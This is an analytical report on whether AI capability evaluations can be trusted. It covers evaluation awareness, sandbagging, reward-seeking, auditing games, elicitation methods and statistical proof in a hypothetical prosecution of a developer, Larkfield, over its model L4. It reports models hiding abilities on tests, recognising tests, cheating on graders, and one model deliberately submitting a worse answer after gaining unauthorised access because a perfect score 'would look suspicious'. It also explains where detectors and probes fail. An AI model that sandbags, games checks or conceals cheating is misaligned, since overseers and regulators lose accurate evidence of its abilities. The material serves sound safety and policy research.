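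Part of that improvement may be illusory, because the training also made both models more likely to mention that they might be in a test. When the researchers edited o3's reasoning to remove remarks about being tested, covert actions became more common, and adding such remarks made them rarer. This is good evidence that recognising a test changes o3's behaviour, since the researchers changed only the reasoning. o3's rate of covert actions outside tests could therefore be higher than 0.4%.

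Neither organisation concluded that o3 was pursuing a secret plan. Apollo Research found that the covert behaviour was mostly a reaction to circumstances, and saw no evidence that models proactively pursued long-term goals. OpenAI had no evidence that the models it and others had deployed by September 2025 could suddenly start scheming in seriously harmful ways. Several generations of more capable models have followed, so OpenAI's statement is only weak reassurance about models in use now.

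### How well models recognise tests

To underperform only on tests of dangerous capabilities, a model must be able to tell them from ordinary use, unless something in the test reveals the consequences of a high score. AISI reported that Claude Opus 4.6 recognised evaluations 80% of the time but said so in only 2.3% of interactions. Many accounts of evaluation awareness cite these figures, which Anthropic published in the model's system card with comparisons to two earlier models.

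| Measure | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks out the test from a pair of conversations (guessing gives 50%) | 62% | 72% | 80% |
| Recognises a single conversation as a test | 15% | 12.5% | 45.5% |
| Mentions a test without a question about it | 11.4% | 11.0% | 2.3% |

The 80% therefore comes from a task in which the model chose between two conversations, one real and one a test. O'Brien repeats the figure without this detail, which makes it sound more impressive than it is. When Opus 4.6 saw only one conversation, as it would in normal use, it recognised 45.5% of the tests. Even that figure is hard to interpret, because AISI's summary does not say how often the model mistook real conversations for tests.

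The two best-known figures together also do not show that Opus 4.6 usually knew it was being tested without saying so. AISI got the 80% by asking the model directly, which can prompt it to draw a distinction it would not otherwise draw. Anthropic separately used a second AI model to interpret Opus 4.6's internal activity during a contrived test about blackmail, and very often found signs of awareness that the text did not mention. But Anthropic sampled 50 points in each response and counted the response if any one of them suggested awareness. If each point had an independent 2% chance of a false alarm, 64% of responses would count even if the model had no awareness. The high rate is suggestive, but the true rate could be much lower.

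In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026), AISI tested models for sabotage of safety research, not for dangerous capabilities. It took records of its own staff using Claude for programming and had models carry out the same tasks in a simulation. Most of the models could not tell the simulated sessions from the real ones better than by guessing, and the best, a preview of Opus 4.5, was right 62% of the time. All of the models more easily recognised the simulations that offered a chance to sabotage research. Testers can therefore make the surroundings realistic, but models may still recognise a test from the task itself.

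This is a serious difficulty for Larkfield, whose biology questions are about weapons. Few ordinary customers ask about those, so L4 could reasonably treat such a question as a test. But a terrorist would ask similar questions, and Souly and colleagues point out that a test still represents use fairly well if the task arouses the same suspicion in both. If L4 gave the terrorist the same poor answers, its low score would be accurate for that kind of use. Someone could still avoid the suspicion with a more innocent-looking request or further training.

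Rates of stated awareness also depend heavily on the test, so comparisons are safest within a single study. In the study by Souly and colleagues, Sonnet 4.5 mentioned the possibility of a test in 26.5% of cases without extended reasoning and 36.3% with it, far above the 11.4% that AISI later reported for the same model. Even so, rates did not decline steadily after the low figure for Opus 4.6. In May 2026 Apollo Research found that Meta's Muse Spark had the highest rate it had yet seen. In June, Anthropic reported in the system card for Claude Sonnet 5 that the model mentioned tests significantly more often than its predecessors and that its internal activity largely distinguished tests from real use, though the effects on its behaviour had so far been modest. Anthropic also noted "some concerning hints related to evaluation awareness" in Claude Opus 4.8, which otherwise behaved better than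 its predecessor.

One likely cause is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task, an automatic grader scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Apollo Research compared early and late versions of a model from an OpenAI reinforcement learning run that aimed only to improve capabilities. The early version explicitly remarked on being evaluated in 2.0% of samples and the late version in 20.6%, although nobody had trained the model to make such remarks.

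### Would seeking reward raise a score or lower it?

A model that learns from a grader may come to do what the grader rewards instead of what its developer wants. The two usually coincide, so the difference is hard to see. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated them by training copies of o3 on many invented documents. According to one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing a task at all costs while OpenAI's leaders wanted honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

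The researchers did this with an early and a late version of o3 from a single run of reinforcement learning, without any safety training. The early version broke its promise 40% of the time when the documents described a grader that wanted the task finished, and 24% when they described one that wanted honesty. For the late version the figures were 87% and 9%, so the gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. A second test, in which the model had to falsify figures in a report to succeed, showed a similar change, as did tests of harmless preferences in programming style, although the increase was small or uncertain in some of the style tests.

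This experiment answers part of the criticism by Summerfield and colleagues because it has a proper control. The prompt did not mention what the grader wanted, and the two copies of each version differed only in the documents they had learned from. But the results concern programming and honesty, so they do not directly show what would happen to L4's biology score.

In most training the grader rewards correct answers, so a model that seeks reward should normally do its best in a biology test, and may even cheat. Højmark and colleagues cite METR's tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, in which the model used its early submissions to find the hidden checks that would be used to grade its final one. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. A model that cheats can appear to be over a capability threshold when it is not, which would be unfair to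 a developer facing a criminal charge.

The score could fall instead if training had taught L4 that evaluators reward caution. L4 might then treat a question about weapons as a test of restraint and deliberately answer badly. The score could also fall if L4 sought approval only to protect some other aim, such as avoiding modification, the example Højmark and colleagues give. A model with that aim would have reason to fail any test in which a high score led to retraining. Their method cannot distinguish seeking approval for this kind of reason from seeking it for its own sake. Their findings therefore suggest that L4's score could depend heavily on what L4 had learned about the test, but not whether the score would rise or fall.

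L4 could learn about a threshold offence from the vast amount of public text it is trained on, which would soon include news reports about the law and arguments over which scores might break it. It could then associate a high biology score with restrictions even if nobody at Larkfield mentioned them. The effect would probably be much weaker than in the experiment, where a short burst of extra training consisted of thousands of documents on one subject. Even then, models did not always recall what the documents had described.

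### The search for unprompted sandbagging

Developers have begun to look for sandbagging in the tests that inform their release decisions. OpenAI made sandbagging a research category in its safety framework in April 2025. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic took a random sample of 1,000 transcripts from its dangerous-capability evaluations and had an older model, Sonnet 4.5, look for refusals, deliberate mistakes and unhelpful answers. Researchers reviewed the suspicious cases and found no explicit sandbagging. This check works best if a model's reasoning reveals what it is doing, and Anthropic accepts that the check could easily miss subtle sandbagging that the model doesn't mention.

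Anthropic also looked for tasks on which Opus 4.6 got worse during training, which might happen if the model began to hide an ability partway through. It found eight among about 200. In three tasks about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, later versions refused to answer. A version without the usual safeguards did not refuse and scored highly, so ordinary safety training explained the lower scores. Two tests of AI research were close to their maximum score and easy to cheat on, and a quirk in how the model handled short contexts explained a cybersecurity result.

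The other two tasks also concerned weapons of these kinds, and refusals did not explain why later versions did worse. After what it called a cursory investigation, Anthropic attributed the falls to harmless variation. That is plausible, since scores on about 200 tasks will sometimes fall for unimportant reasons, but these are the results a sceptical regulator would most want to examine further. The method would also miss a model that kept improving while holding something back, because its scores would not fall.

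In a third check, Anthropic suppressed the internal activity associated with recognising tests and refusing requests. If Opus 4.6 had been underperforming because it recognised a test, its scores should have risen, but they did not change significantly on two sets of practical biology questions. However, Anthropic does not use these questions to judge its thresholds, and in the blackmail test the same technique had reduced unspoken awareness of being tested without removing it. Anthropic had also hoped to measure whether Opus 4.6 could misbehave rarely enough to get through pre-release testing, but under-elicitation made that result too unreliable to use.

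Apollo Research, an outside tester, has reported mixed results. In tests before Claude Sonnet 4.5's release in September 2025, it found evidence that a version of the model strategically underperformed. In its brief account, Apollo did not say what the model had read about the consequences of a high score, and it usually creates situations in which deception would be useful. In March 2026 it reported low rates of sandbagging in a nearly final version of GPT-5.4. It declined to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. According to Anthropic's system card, Apollo saw no egregious misbehaviour in preliminary tests, but the model mentioned being tested so often that Apollo did not expect to learn much without substantial further experiments.

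The closest to an unprompted case is an incident that Højmark and colleagues cite from Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos. A model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers for a task, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". Nobody had suggested that a high score would be a problem. But the model was concealing cheating rather than a dangerous ability, and its reduced score may still have been higher than it could have earned honestly.

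None of these studies and system cards reports a model that sandbagged unprompted in a test that decided its release. This is limited reassurance, because testers can't reliably spot sandbagging. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), testers examined five models, some of which other researchers had trained to underperform, and misclassified three of the five.

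## Experiments on finding capability that a test missed

A tester who doubts a low score can try harder to raise it. The elicitation gap is the difference between a model's score in an ordinary test and its score after this extra effort. Models that are not sandbagging also have a gap, and it can be much larger than the 12 points between L4's two scores.

### How far scores move with effort

Published tests usually limit how many tokens (words and fragments of words) a model may process, and many accept only one answer. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), most of them at AISI, relaxed both limits in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. They let six models released between May 2025 and March 2026 process at least 5 million tokens per attempt and submit up to 999 answers. The table shows the average gains in points, compared with the usual token limit and with the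 model's first answer.

| Test | Larger token limit | Repeated answers |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 11.9 | 17.3 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 11.7 | 6.4 |
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | 1.3 | 10.4 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 0.3 | 14.4 |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 0.3 | 14.2 |

The two columns overlap because they come from the same runs. Raising the limit made little difference on the two software tests, partly because testers already allow generous limits.

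For most of these tests, a run in the last column counted as a success if any of its answers was right. Repeated answers are most useful to someone who can recognise the right one. On Humanity's Last Exam, they added 25.2 points when the model was told after each try whether it was correct, and 9.3 points when it was not. A hacker often finds out immediately whether a break-in has worked, while a novice growing a virus may wait days to find out whether it has grown.

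In separate hacking challenges, all ten models were still improving when they reached the limit of 50 million tokens. McFadyen and colleagues deliberately used simple methods and describe their results as a lower bound on what testers could elicit.

Better scaffolding can produce larger gains. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) cites work by Pimpale and colleagues in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 33% of a set of software problems with light elicitation and 62.2% with more effort. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), METR found that on certain tasks elicitation made much more difference than the model version. A score published without a description of the elicitation is therefore more a measure of one test set-up than of the model.

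There is no standard way to correct the score from a weak test. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), capable models built scaffolding for weaker ones. The gains over 72 runs were large, but they shrank as the models receiving help got stronger. McFadyen and colleagues, however, found that newer models usually made better use of large token limits than older ones. If a regulator added ten points to every developer's score, the result would be too high for some models and too low for others.

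### Training an open model towards harm

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download and retrain. Before the release, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, tried to find out how dangerous someone else could make it. They imagined an adversary with strong technical skills and at least $1 million for computing, but unable to build such a model from scratch. They used OpenAI's best training methods to stop the model from refusing harmful requests and to train it to do better at biology and hacking.

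On one set of questions about biological threats, the safety-trained model scored zero because it refused to answer. After the extra training, it beat the human experts' score of about 20%, but it was still worse than them at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. Most of the improvement in biology came from ending the refusals and giving the model a web browser. Neither helped much with hacking, where the original model had never refused and browsing seldom found anything useful. The retrained model failed every task in a simulated computer network unless the testers gave it hints.

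OpenAI had judged its o3 model below the High threshold in its safety framework. The retrained gpt-oss did worse than o3 on almost all of the company's own tests and about as well on a set of outside biology tests. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss.

This is fairly good evidence about what such an adversary could have achieved in mid-2025. But Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data was limited, that their scaffolding was simple, and that someone could restore the biology documents OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. An attacker might also do better by trying many times. They extrapolate that the model would solve 75% of professional-level hacking challenges if given 367 attempts at each. That many attempts may be practical for someone searching a copy of a program for flaws, but would probably attract attention on a live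 system.

### What people could do and what the model might do

The study of gpt-oss estimated what people could get a model to do. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* calls this human-bounding elicitation. The paper distinguishes it from generalization-bounding elicitation, which estimates what the model itself might do once in use, when new circumstances could bring out behaviour it did not show in testing.

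In human-bounding elicitation, testers stand in for the people who might misuse the model, so the estimate is sound if the testers have at least as much skill and time as those people. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, gives the example of 100 full-time contractors, who would probably outmatch any likely group of lone terrorists. But no team can outmatch everyone who will ever download an open model, and elicitation methods keep improving after the test. If Larkfield keeps L4 on its own servers instead of publishing the weights, which it could not take back, it can repeat the tests as methods improve and withdraw the model if necessary.

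Generalization-bounding elicitation requires more than a skilled team, because the model itself may be causing the low score. Testers must either show that sandbagging is unlikely or train the model in a way that would remove it. That training works only if the model also holds back on the training tasks and doing so lowers its reward. A model that underperforms on a single important task might never do so in training. Redwood Research also worries about more ordinary failures, such as when a model does best with a strategy no human would use, which people cannot demonstrate and may not recognise.

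Both kinds of estimate would matter under S. 5493. Uplift in weapons design is mostly about what people could do with a model, while the capacity to deceive humans is also about what the model might do without being asked.

### Recovering abilities that researchers had hidden

Elicitation methods are hard to check on an ordinary model, because nobody knows how much ability is left to find. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, used models that showed certain abilities only when the prompt contained a password. They could measure the full ability with the password, and then see how much of that ability each method recovered without the password.

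Fine-tuning, or further training on a small set of examples, worked very well. For tasks with long answers, such as programming and mathematics, one correct example was often enough to recover most of the hidden ability. Multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred examples. Training on one subject usually recovered ability in others too. Examples from a weaker model recovered only part of the ability. Greenblatt and colleagues note that this last result weakens the conclusions of tests like Anthropic's on Claude 3, which used examples from an earlier Claude.

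When the researchers had no correct examples but could recognise a good answer, they used reinforcement learning. This often worked too, but it failed in mathematics when the locked model's initial answers were so poor that there was almost nothing to reward.

Hofstätter and colleagues compared several methods on password-locked models in 2025. According to *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026), methods based on fine-tuning were generally more effective in that comparison than giving the model examples in its prompt.

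Correct examples can be hard to obtain, so Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, tried a method that needs none. They made small random changes to a model's weights and gave it the test again. These changes normally make a model worse, but in a sandbagging model they may disrupt whatever holds the score down before they damage the ability. For each model, the researchers tried five random patterns at 100 strengths and compared the best result with the original score.

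One small model answered questions about hazardous knowledge with and without instructions to underperform. The best altered version of the model scored 2.5 times as high as the original with the instructions, and 1.05 times as high without them. A simple classifier used this ratio to judge whether a model had been told to underperform, and was right 96.2% of the time on models it had not seen in training.

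Mistral Large was the only model in the study that underperformed without being instructed or specially trained to do so. It was told to do its best, but it also read a note saying that its developer would not deploy it if it did too well in mathematics. It answered 20 of 30 questions correctly, while two of the altered versions answered all 30 correctly. Tice and colleagues warn that harder tasks may be too fragile for the method.

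### The auditing game

In these studies, the researchers knew which models were locked. In December 2025 AISI published *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, which reports a harder exercise it had run with Anthropic and the research organisation FAR.AI. A red team of three or four people prepared five models and chose the tests, and a blue team of the same size had to identify which models were sandbagging.

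Cedar underperformed broadly, and Oak only on hacking challenges. The other three models, Baobab, Maple and Yew, were honest, but Baobab overused double negatives and Maple sometimes switched languages while reasoning. The blue team knew none of this, but it could compare each model with a small reference model that it knew to be honest. To win, it had to put the chance of sandbagging at 90% or more for both Cedar and Oak and at 50% or less for each honest model, and support every accusation with clear evidence.

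In the first phase, the blue team had 160 hours of staff time and could not train the models. It used AI tools to help read transcripts and tried a wide range of prompts, including Bible verses, looking for surprising improvements. Neither method worked. Cedar's mistakes looked like those of an honest but weaker model, and new prompts raised its scores less than they raised those of some honest models. One AI tool flagged Baobab as suspicious, partly because its score of 49.9% was so close to 50%. The team also suspected Yew, which was only a copy of the reference model with extra parts that did nothing, because a model of Yew's apparent size was expected to do better.

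The team also used probes, simple classifiers that look for a pattern in a model's internal activity, in this case one associated with dishonest statements. The probes reacted correctly to Cedar on many tests, but they also reacted to Baobab's double negatives and failed on Oak. The team did not trust them enough to rely on them. It put the chance of sandbagging above 90% for all three honest models and at 25% for Cedar, which it called the only model that should be deployed. It was right only about Oak. (The rules rewarded confident answers, so the team probably exaggerated its estimates.)

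In the second phase, the team had another 80 hours and could train the models. It took a question from a test, added a correct answer from a stronger model, and trained the model being tested on that single example. Cedar's scores rose sharply, and the team raised its estimate for Cedar to 96%. It also correctly cleared Maple. But it had no time to train any model on the hacking challenges, so it wrongly cleared Oak and continued to suspect Baobab and Yew. It judged two of the five models correctly.

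After the game, the researchers gave Oak the same training on a hacking challenge, and its score rose by about 35 points. A single example was therefore enough to restore both sandbaggers' full performance. Teaching the models not to refuse harmful requests did not help, although it had in earlier studies. Training on one test improved Cedar's results on others but did not improve Oak's hacking, because Oak held back only on hacking tasks.

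### When honest models improve too

The same training also raised the scores of honest models. Baobab gained ten points on difficult science questions, so the team continued to suspect it. The reference model gained ten points on a reasoning test. Most models' scores at noughts and crosses rose to nearly 100%, because their opponent always played the same way and they could win by copying the moves in the example.

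These gains were real, but treating them as signs of sandbagging caused the false alarm. One good example may show an honest model what kind of answer the test requires, or a better way to approach the problem. Taylor and Bloom, two of the researchers, point out in their commentary *Auditing games for sandbagging paper* that a password-locked model is not structurally different from an honest one that testers have under-elicited, because each would do better under some condition that the testers have not found. Training can also teach a model something new. The password raised Oak's hacking score by only 13 points, far less than the training did, so a gain from training does not measure how much a model was hiding.

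Suppose L4's score rises from 54% to 66% after training on one example. Larkfield then knows that L4 can score 66%, which may be all it needs for a safety decision. But the gain is close to Baobab's, so it is weak evidence that L4, or anyone at Larkfield, had hidden the ability. Whether the ability was hidden still matters because, as the AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* explains, a model that sandbags may be deceptive in other ways that training on one test would not reveal.

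The noise method also worked much less well on these models. On tasks where a model was sandbagging, the best altered version scored on average 1.09 times as high as the original, compared with 1.04 times on tasks where the model was performing well. If the original scored 50%, those scores would be about 55% and 52%, a difference that would be hard to interpret without already knowing whether the model was sandbagging.

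One blue team and ten models, including five from a practice round, are too few to estimate how often testers would be wrong. In the practice round, which used simpler models, the blue team caught one of two sandbaggers and accused no honest model. A model that sandbagged for its own reasons might be easier to catch than Cedar, since it might have to work out in writing when to hold back. But it might resist training that a password-locked model would not resist. Researchers have few natural examples of sandbagging to practise on. When UK AISI searched the records of its past tests, it found some soft refusals but no evidence of sandbagging.

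### Training that the model can recognise

In 2026, Jang and colleagues studied when reinforcement learning fails to bring out a model's abilities. Developers now use this kind of training to look for dangerous abilities before a release, but it cannot work if the model never makes a good attempt. Their test models resisted it on biosecurity and AI research tasks while still doing well on related ones. However, fine-tuning on examples of normal work quickly recovered the abilities, and both monitoring the models and adding noise to their weights could detect the resistance.

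Fine-tuning is harder when nobody can supply good examples, as may happen once a model knows more than its testers. *Removing Sandbagging in LLMs by Training with Weak Supervision*, a 2026 conference paper, found that weaker supervisors could still reliably recover hidden ability if they used fine-tuning and reinforcement learning together. According to a summary from MATS, a research training programme, reinforcement learning alone almost always taught the model to exploit its supervisor's mistakes, and fine-tuning alone fell short when the supervisor was much weaker than the model.

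The combination became much less effective when the model could tell training from real use, because it could then perform well in training and hold back afterwards. With a very weak supervisor, the share of the model's true ability that training recovered fell from 88% to 36% in mathematics and from 99% to 60% in science, according to The Decoder's *Researchers may have found a way to stop AI models from intentionally playing dumb during safety evaluations*. Evaluation awareness can therefore undermine this training as well as the original test.

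Methods may also succeed on artificial sandbaggers mainly because those models are easy to unlock. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) argues that the hidden abilities of earlier password-locked models, and of models instructed to underperform, were too easy to recover, so recovering them is poor evidence that the same methods would work on more capable models.

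Other researchers have tried to bring out hidden ability by intervening in a model's internal activity. *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026) acknowledges that its method requires access to the weights, and that a tester with this access could already use fine-tuning. According to *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026), probes vary in reliability from model to model and perform poorly on kinds of deception that differ from those they were trained on.

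Testers who see only a model's answers have fewer methods available. Small models that follow an instruction to underperform tend to favour certain answer positions, which could be a warning sign whatever the score. In *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026), one such model chose the fifth or sixth option in nearly 58% of its answers.

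### What each method lets a tester say

| Method | Access | Expertise and cost | What the tester can state |
|---|---|---|---|
| More tokens and attempts | Ordinary use, in large volumes | Little special skill; up to 50 million tokens per attempt in AISI's hacking challenges | The model can do at least this much within this budget |
| Prompts and scaffolding | Ordinary use, preferably without safeguards | Skilled engineers and time to experiment | The model can do at least this much with these tools |
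| Reading transcripts | Full records, including the model's reasoning | Many hours of staff time, even with AI tools | Some answers look suspicious; a clean record means little |
| Probes | The model's internal activity | Specialists, and honest examples for comparison | The model needs further testing |
| Weight noise | Permission to alter the weights | Easy to set up, but about 500 repetitions of the test | A large gain suggests hidden ability; a small one is ambiguous |
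| Fine-tuning on correct answers | Permission to train the model | Someone able to write the answers; sometimes one is enough | The model can do at least this much after brief training, whatever the reason for its earlier score |
| Extended training for the dangerous task | Permission to train, and a reliable way to grade answers | A specialist team; OpenAI assumed an adversary with $1 million or more | People with similar resources could probably get about this much today |

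Three of these statements set a minimum for what the model can do. Only the last comes close to setting a maximum, and it depends on how the testers compare with the people they stand in for and assumes that the model did not resist the training. Redwood Research accepts that elicitation will be imprecise and would add a safety margin to allow for this. If Larkfield's best effort brought L4 to 58%, two points below its threshold, a cautious company would treat the model as having crossed the threshold.

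Lack of access is the main obstacle for outside testers. AISI found that methods using only a model's answers were largely ineffective against sandbagging, and that developers often don't give outside testers the access that better methods need. An outside laboratory that could use L4 only through Larkfield's website might show that the model scores at least 66%, but it could not try the fine-tuning that exposed Cedar.

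Obtaining even a single example for fine-tuning can also be difficult. In the auditing game, a stronger model supplied the correct answers, but the developer of the world's most capable model has no stronger one to use. AISI adds that a perfect performance may be impossible to demonstrate for messy, open-ended tasks. For L4, the example would be a correct answer to a question about making a biological weapon. Few people are qualified to write one, and Larkfield would have to keep it secret.

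## Proving in court that a model crossed the line

Suppose prosecutors charge Larkfield with releasing L4 above the capability threshold. They would have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that L4 had the forbidden ability when Larkfield released it, and that Larkfield had whatever state of mind the statute requires. The ordinary American rules of proof give a fair idea of how such a trial would go.

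### Forty tasks

Imagine that a regulator has set the threshold at success on more than half of all laboratory-planning tasks of a certain kind, and that a government laboratory gives L4 40 of them. The 40 tasks are only a sample, and L4 might do better or worse on another 40. (The law could avoid this problem by forbidding any model that passes more than 20 of 40 named tasks, but it would then be banning a score rather than an ability.)

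A statistician would ask how often a model exactly on the line, which succeeds half the time, would do as well as L4 by luck. The calculation is the same as for 40 tosses of a fair coin. Such a model would succeed 25 or more times in 7.7% of tests and 26 or more times in 4.0%. At the 5% level, 26 or more successes show that L4 is above the line and, by the same reasoning, 14 or fewer show that it is below. A score from 15 to 25 shows neither, even though 25 out of 40 is 62.5%.

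L4's earlier result has the same weakness. With scaffolding, it answered 66% of Larkfield's troubleshooting questions correctly, against a threshold of 60%. If there were 100 questions and the threshold applies to questions of that kind in general, a model with a true accuracy of exactly 60% would score 66 or more about 13% of the time. L4 would have needed a score of 69 to bring that chance below 5%.

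The formula used to calculate statistical uncertainty can decide a borderline case. Testers often report a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that should capture the true success rate in 95% of repeated tests. For 26 successes out of 40, the standard formula gives an interval of 50.2% to 79.8%, which is entirely above a 50% threshold. The Wilson interval is 49.5% to 77.9%, which includes the threshold. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) compared such formulas on tens of thousands of simulated tests and found that the standard one usually makes the interval too narrow when a test is small. Even with 100 questions, the standard formula's 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. The paper recommends the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one, which starts from an explicit assumption about the likely success rates.

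Related tasks weaken the evidence further. If the 40 tasks come in ten groups of four, and L4 always passes or fails all four tasks in a group, the laboratory has only ten independent results. L4 would then have to pass nine groups, or 36 tasks, before luck became an unlikely explanation at the 5% level.

A longer test would help. With 400 unrelated tasks, 217 successes (54%) would be enough, and a model that truly succeeds 60% of the time would almost always reach that number. On the 40-task test, the same model would reach 26 successes less than a third of the time. But good tasks are expensive. Bowyer and colleagues mention a set of 510 legal documents, labelled with the help of law students and lawyers, that cost an estimated $2 million. Tasks about weapons would be harder to staff, because fewer people can write and mark them than can practise law.

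### Why 5% is not reasonable doubt

The 4.0% is the chance of such a high score if L4 is exactly on the line, not the chance that L4 is on the line given the score. *Reference Guide on Statistics and Research Methods* (Kaye and Stern, 2025), a chapter of a handbook for American judges, illustrates the difference with the US Senate, where three-quarters of the members are men although hardly any men are senators. It lists court opinions that confuse the two chances, including one from the Supreme Court. In a drug case, a plaintiff whose result had a 15% chance of arising by luck argued that she was therefore 85% certain to be right, which would easily have met the civil standard.

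To judge from a score how likely it is that L4 is over the line, jurors would also need to know how likely that was before the test. Suppose prosecutors test 1,000 models, of which 100 can do 70% of such tasks and the other 900 are exactly on the line. About 81 of the 100 would score 26 or more, and so would about 36 of the 900. Nearly a third of the models with such a score would therefore be lawful, even though the test was within its 5% limit.

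Prosecutors could require more successes. The table shows how many they would need under stricter rules and how often a model that is truly above the line would reach that number.

| Limit on false alarms for a model exactly on the line | Successes needed out of 40 | Chance that a 60% model gets there | Chance that a 70% model gets there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 26 | 32% | 81% |
| 1% | 28 | 13% | 58% |
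| 0.1% | 31 | 2% | 20% |

The strictest rule would miss four out of five models that can do 70% of the tasks. It would still not measure reasonable doubt, because it leaves out everything the jury knows apart from the score.

Elicitation can also inflate a model's score if the government's experts try ten set-ups and report only the best result. Assuming the runs are independent, a model exactly on the line has about a one-in-three chance of reaching 26 at least once by luck. The experts can address this by rerunning the best set-up on fresh tasks. Kaye and Stern suggest that lawyers ask an expert what other analyses he tried and how they came out.

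The scores from 15 to 25 also help explain what a developer means when it says it "could not rule out" a crossing. A score of 15, or 37.5%, is too high to rule one out at the 5% level and far too low to prove one, so it would justify precautions but not a conviction. But an acquittal would not mean that L4 was safe, because a test this small often misses a model that is moderately over the line.

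### What the tasks measure

Showing that a result was very unlikely to occur by chance rules out only luck. Kaye and Stern describe a Nevada casino whose craps tables kept 6% of the money bet instead of the expected 20%. The casino made an insurance claim for theft by its employees. The court accepted that something was wrong but not that these employees were to blame, since other people might have been cheating. L4's lawyers could similarly offer other explanations for a high score. The questions might have leaked into its training data, or L4 might have found a way to cheat. The National Academies' *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence* (2025), which includes Kaye and Stern's chapter, warns that such leaks can make a system look better than it is.

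A harder question is whether success on the tasks means that L4 is dangerous. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) lists the assumptions a developer makes when it uses an evaluation to argue that a model is safe. The testers must have thought of every way the model could cause the harm, their tasks must be good proxies for the real-world activity, and they must have elicited the model's capabilities.

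A prosecutor has two advantages over a developer arguing that a model is safe. She needs to prove only one route to harm, and poor elicitation can only make L4 look less capable than it is. But she has more trouble with the test tasks. The developer needs tasks that any model capable of the dangerous act could also do, so that failure suggests that the model can't do the act. For a conviction, success must show that the model can do the dangerous act or, in Larkfield's case, significantly help someone do it. Planning an experiment on paper may be necessary for making a weapon but far from sufficient. The defence would certainly cite the laboratory trial in which novices with AI did no better at the core work than novices without it.

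A model's hacking ability is easier to prove, because a tester can have the model attack a copy of a well-defended network, which is almost the dangerous act itself.

Barnett and Thiergart want regulators to make developers publish and justify their assumptions. Such a document could also be useful in court, because a manager who had signed a statement explaining why Larkfield's elicitation was adequate could hardly claim later that nobody had thought about the matter.

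### When a detector flags a model

Prosecutors may also want to show that a low score was deliberate. Suppose that 5% of models sandbag, and that a detector catches 80% of those but also wrongly flags 20% of honest models. Out of 1,000 models, it would flag 40 of the 50 that sandbag and 190 of the 950 that are honest. Only 40 of the 230 flagged models would be sandbagging, or about 17%, though a juror told that the detector is right 80% of the time might well assume the figure was 80%.

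Nobody knows the true figures, least of all the share of ordinary models that sandbag, and the probability that a flagged model is sandbagging depends heavily on that share. If half of all models sandbagged, the probability would be 80%. Evidence about the particular case can also change it. An email telling Larkfield's staff to keep the score down would greatly raise the estimated probability of sandbagging before anyone ran the detector.

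If 5% of models sandbag, a flag from one detector would establish a 95% probability of sandbagging only if that detector wrongly flagged no more than about one honest model in 450. Using several detectors would help if their mistakes were unrelated. A second flag would raise the probability from 17% to 46%, and a third to 77%. But a harmless quirk in the way a model writes might cause every detector to flag it wrongly.

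The same detector is better at clearing models. Of the 770 it does not flag, only ten, or 1.3%, are sandbaggers. That might help Larkfield's defence if the judge and jury could follow the calculation. According to Kaye and Stern, American courts have rarely used such calculations outside parentage tests and the analysis of mixed DNA samples.

Even certainty that L4 sandbagged would not prove the offence, because L4 might have hidden an ability that was still below the threshold.

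### The ability on the day of release

L4's weights stay the same after release unless Larkfield changes them, but people get better at using them. Suppose Larkfield released L4 in March, when its own best efforts produced a score of 54%, and a university publishes new scaffolding in September that raises the score to 66%. Nobody could have obtained that score in March. Whether L4 already had the ability then depends on what "ability" means in the statute. If it means what people can achieve with existing tools, L4 acquired the ability in September. If it means whatever the weights make possible, L4 was already over the line in March, and Larkfield released a forbidden model with no way of knowing.

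If the law counted everything a model's weights make possible, it would be hard on careful developers, because almost any advanced model might turn out years later to have been illegal. But counting only existing tools would let a developer release a model a week before finishing the scaffolding that would take it over the threshold. Legislators could instead count tools that the developer had, or could reasonably have expected others to build soon. The offence would then at least depend on something the developer could have known, though lawyers would argue about what it should have expected.

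An expert who wants to reconstruct what L4 could do in March needs the version Larkfield released and the tools available then. If L4 can search the scientific literature, the expert must also exclude papers published later. The National Academies' manual advises that courts may need to examine an AI system both at precise points in its life and against current best practice. Those two tests give opposite answers for L4, so the judge would have to tell the jury which one to apply.

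If Larkfield keeps L4 on its own servers and continues to sell access after reading the September paper, prosecutors can avoid much of this by bringing charges for the later months, when the ability and the company's knowledge of it are both easier to prove. If Larkfield published the weights in March, it cannot take them back, and the charge would probably have to concern what it knew then. Larkfield would also be breaking a ban on possession in September, even if it had stopped selling L4, unless the law allowed a grace period.

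### Who holds the evidence

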